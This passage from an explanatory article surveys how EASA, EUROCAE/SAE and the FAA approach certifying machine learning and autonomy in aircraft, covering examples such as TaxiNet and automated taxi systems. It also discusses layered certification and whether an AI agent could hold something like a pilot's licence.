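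EASA doesn't require formal proof for machine learning, but Bezzecchi and colleagues write that it is exploring formal analysis of neural networks and run-time monitors as acceptable ways to comply. One EASA objective calls for measurable limits on how a model will perform on new data, which developers would normally support with both tests and theory. Proofs that an aircraft using TaxiNet stays on the runway when the network's errors are within set bounds could help meet this objective, although someone would still have to show how often real errors exceed those bounds.

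mefby reports that EASA considers it impossible to verify every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system, and aims instead to limit where the system operates and manage the remaining uncertainty. For a camera network that is hard to dispute. For a small agent it gives up more than necessary, because a model checker really can cover every combination of a short list of beliefs.

Level 3 also needs a substitute for the supervising pilot. According to mefby, the draft describes two options, a remote person who steps in when alerted and an independent oversight system that does a human supervisor's job. If the brakes failed with only a few seconds to react, the remote person would probably be too late. The oversight system resembles NASA's EVAA monitors and would need its own certification evidence.

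### An ethical assessment that leaves out the brakes

EASA asks for an ethical assessment, but not for a ranking of harms like Ethan's. In a set of EASA slides, *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, Waller says developers should avoid unfair bias at any level. For Level 2 systems, they should also make sure the AI doesn't create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate its user, and that it has no "socially unacceptable characteristics".

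These questions are sensible for a cockpit assistant, but only the last is close to relevant for an aircraft that has to choose between endangering a worker and endangering a crossing airliner, and it doesn't specify a test for the developer to pass. An agent that ranked harms in reverse order would show no bias or manipulation. Hopefully, the ordinary safety assessment would catch the error.

The slides draw on a survey that asked 231 aviation professionals about scenarios including monitoring pilots' bodies, recognising speech and allocating airlines to terminals. None of the scenarios involved choosing whom to endanger. Only 6% of the 2,395 reasons respondents gave for not accepting AI concerned risks to aviation safety, so it isn't surprising that the resulting assessment concentrates on how people and AI interact.

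### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE are writing ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft in early December 2026, with a target of 31 December.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft and has no scale of autonomy. Its first issue applies only to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C, a limit based on how dangerous a failure would be. It excludes human factors and information security, and the committee doesn't list ethical assessment among its topics.

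The level C limit would exclude a camera network whose mistake alone could put an aircraft on an occupied runway. Developers could try to lower the network's level by adding an independent system that stops the aircraft, such as one that uses GPS and a map and sends its own brake command. They can't lower it just by calling the network a small part of a larger system, because EASA gives no credit for that.

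A proposal in EASA's draft may offer another workaround. mefby describes the proposal, which would reduce the required level by one step when an AI system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A level B network might then qualify as level C and fall within the new standard, but a level A network would still be excluded.

Under the draft standard, developers set requirements for the network's performance and data, check the trained model against them, and then show that it performs as well on the aircraft's computer. The FAA worries that the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The concern seems fair, since TaxiNet's weaknesses became clear when outsiders tested the finished network without knowing how Boeing had trained it.

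### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles rather than detailed rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues list seven, among them starting with low-risk uses, approving models that no longer learn before those that still do, and trying new methods only where existing ones clearly fall short. Another, "avoid personification", means that responsibility stays with the people who design the system. None of the seven sorts systems by autonomy or requires a separate ethical assessment.

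The first worked case was deliberately modest. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network was level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA agreed on how this evidence could show compliance in an "issue paper", a document that settles a new question for one project.

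For other systems, the FAA expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the finished model meets them. These characteristics include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover every valid input. Simulation could supply much of this evidence. A proof could help most with sensitivity, for example by showing that no small change to an image moves the position estimate by more than half a metre.

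Recommending an altitude is very different from deciding to line up on a runway. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that the FAA and EASA intend to coordinate, and that their leaders will regularly review certification routes and flight-deck automation.

| | Highest autonomy covered | Formal proof | Ethical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Level 2 | Under study as a way to comply | Yes, mainly about bias and effects on users |
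| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Level 3 | Exhaustive proof not expected | Yes |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | No scale, but nothing above software level C | Performance evidence comes first | None listed |
| FAA roadmap | No scale, starting with low-risk uses | Case by case | None listed |

### Aircraft that taxi or take off by themselves

Several civil aircraft have taxied or taken off automatically, but a successful flight and an approval are very different things:

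| Aircraft | What it does | Approval milestone |
|---|---|---|
| EHang EH216-S | Carries two passengers with no pilot and takes off vertically | Chinese type certificate in October 2023, operators certified in March 2025 |
| Cessna 208B with Reliable Robotics' system | Automates taxi, take-off and landing; flew with nobody on board in November 2023 | FAA accepted the certification plan in 2023 |
| Cessna 208B with Xwing's system | Flew automatically from gate to gate in 2021, with a safety pilot | Demonstration; Joby bought the autonomy business in 2024 |
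| Airbus A350-1000 | Taxied, took off and landed using cameras in a project that ended in 2020, with pilots on board | Demonstration only |
| Embraer E2 airliners | Automatic take-off with pilots on board | Announced in 2024, with certification planned for 2025 |

EHang's certificate for the EH216-S shows that a regulator can approve a pilotless passenger aircraft. But the EH216-S takes off vertically from its pad, so it doesn't have to follow a taxi route, stop at a hold-short line or reject a take-off before V1.

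Reliable Robotics' programme is more relevant here, because a Cessna 208B has to do all of those things. When the FAA accepts a certification plan, it agrees on what the company will have to show, but it hasn't yet judged whether the company has shown it.

Airbus used about 450 of its project's more than 500 flights to gather video and six to test the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings on each. The six test flights show that the technology can work, but thirty take-offs are too few to show how reliable it is.

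Boeing has worked with EASA on an experimental automatic taxi system, one of the examples in the 2024 concept paper. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the system takes in the clearance and plans a route while the crew monitors it and can override it. Keeping the crew in charge makes approval easier to imagine, but it doesn't settle what evidence regulators could accept in place of a crew's oversight when the aircraft is unmanned.

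### Certifying in layers

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying each in a suitable way. The lowest layer reacts, as an autopilot does when it corrects the steering. The middle layer follows explicit rules. The top layer applies broader principles when the rules don't cover the situation or following them would do more harm. Applied to an aircraft at the runway, the layers might look like this (the examples are illustrations):

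| Layer | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Keep to the centreline and brake at 2 m/s² | Control analysis, simulation and tests on the aircraft |
| Rules | Don't line up without clearance | Model checking and DO-178C tests |
| Principles | With no brakes, leave the runway on the side where nobody is standing | Public approval of the policy, then model checking and test scenarios |

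One attraction is that regulators could start with the layers they already know. They have decades of experience with the bottom layer, and the middle one consists largely of rules they wrote. But Fisher and colleagues warn that nobody can yet turn written standards directly into specifications a tool can check, and that most standards contain little about autonomy or uncertainty.

The layers also help after an accident, when investigators need to know why the software acted. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in memory with one that speeds to avoid a crash. The first acted on a faulty belief, while the second applied a principle that a regulator might not accept. In Germany, they note, a driver may not break the limit even to save a life. An aircraft could cross a hold-short line for either reason, and each would need a different repair.

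The weak point is the boundary between layers. If the brakes fail, the rule layer has to detect that its rules no longer work and hand over to the principles. If it hands over too late, even a perfect policy in the top layer is useless, and if it hands over too readily, the aircraft breaks rules it could have obeyed. Someone therefore has to certify the handover as well. Fisher and colleagues also leave open what counts as a good decision, so a regulator adopting their scheme would still need someone to specify the principles in the top layer.

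### Should an agent have a pilot's licence?

A regulator could test an agent that does a pilot's job the way it tests pilots. The agent would answer questions on the rules of the air, handle set emergencies in a simulator and receive permission for particular aircraft and conditions. Examiners already know how to do this. They could restrict a new agent to quiet airports in daylight, recheck it every year and withdraw its permission if it performed badly. An agent can also take a far longer exam than any human, and a correction after one failure can reach every aircraft that uses the agent.

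A licence would also grant authority, which a type certificate doesn't. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi argues that aviation must certify intelligent machines and also define the authority under which they operate. For example, someone has to decide whether an agent may refuse a controller's instruction, and a list of software requirements is poorly suited to settling that.

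Examiners take much for granted when they test a person. A candidate who handles three emergencies well will probably handle a fourth, and nobody needs to test whether the candidate can tell a person from a runway light. Examiners can't safely assume the same of software. In AeroCopilotBench, for example, language models' scores on written aviation questions poorly predicted how they handled emergencies.

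The 1,500 flight hours a US airline pilot generally needs as a minimum would also be far too little evidence for an agent. If an agent flew that long without a serious failure, we could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once every 500 hours. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is once in a billion hours.

Regulators accept this for people partly because pilots don't all make the same mistake. Suppose a pilot has a bad habit that causes an accident once in 10,000 flights. At 500 flights a year, that pilot would have one accident every 20 years on average. A thousand aircraft running an agent with the same fault, each flying five times a day, would average one every two days.

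The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects on other grounds. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers. The FAA's principle against personification also counts against licensing an agent. Pilots have good reason to be careful because losing their licence means losing their livelihood, and an agent has no livelihood to lose. If the agent held the licence, its manufacturer might more easily blame the agent for an accident.

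Fisher and colleagues use the idea more narrowly, treating the human licence as a source of requirements. Engineers would list what a pilot must know and be able to do, add the abilities that examiners assume every adult has, and turn each into something the manufacturer must demonstrate. This seems better because it keeps the useful contents of the licence without adopting its standard of proof. A regulator could still add a final simulator exam with emergencies the developers hadn't seen, such as a brake failure during line-up.
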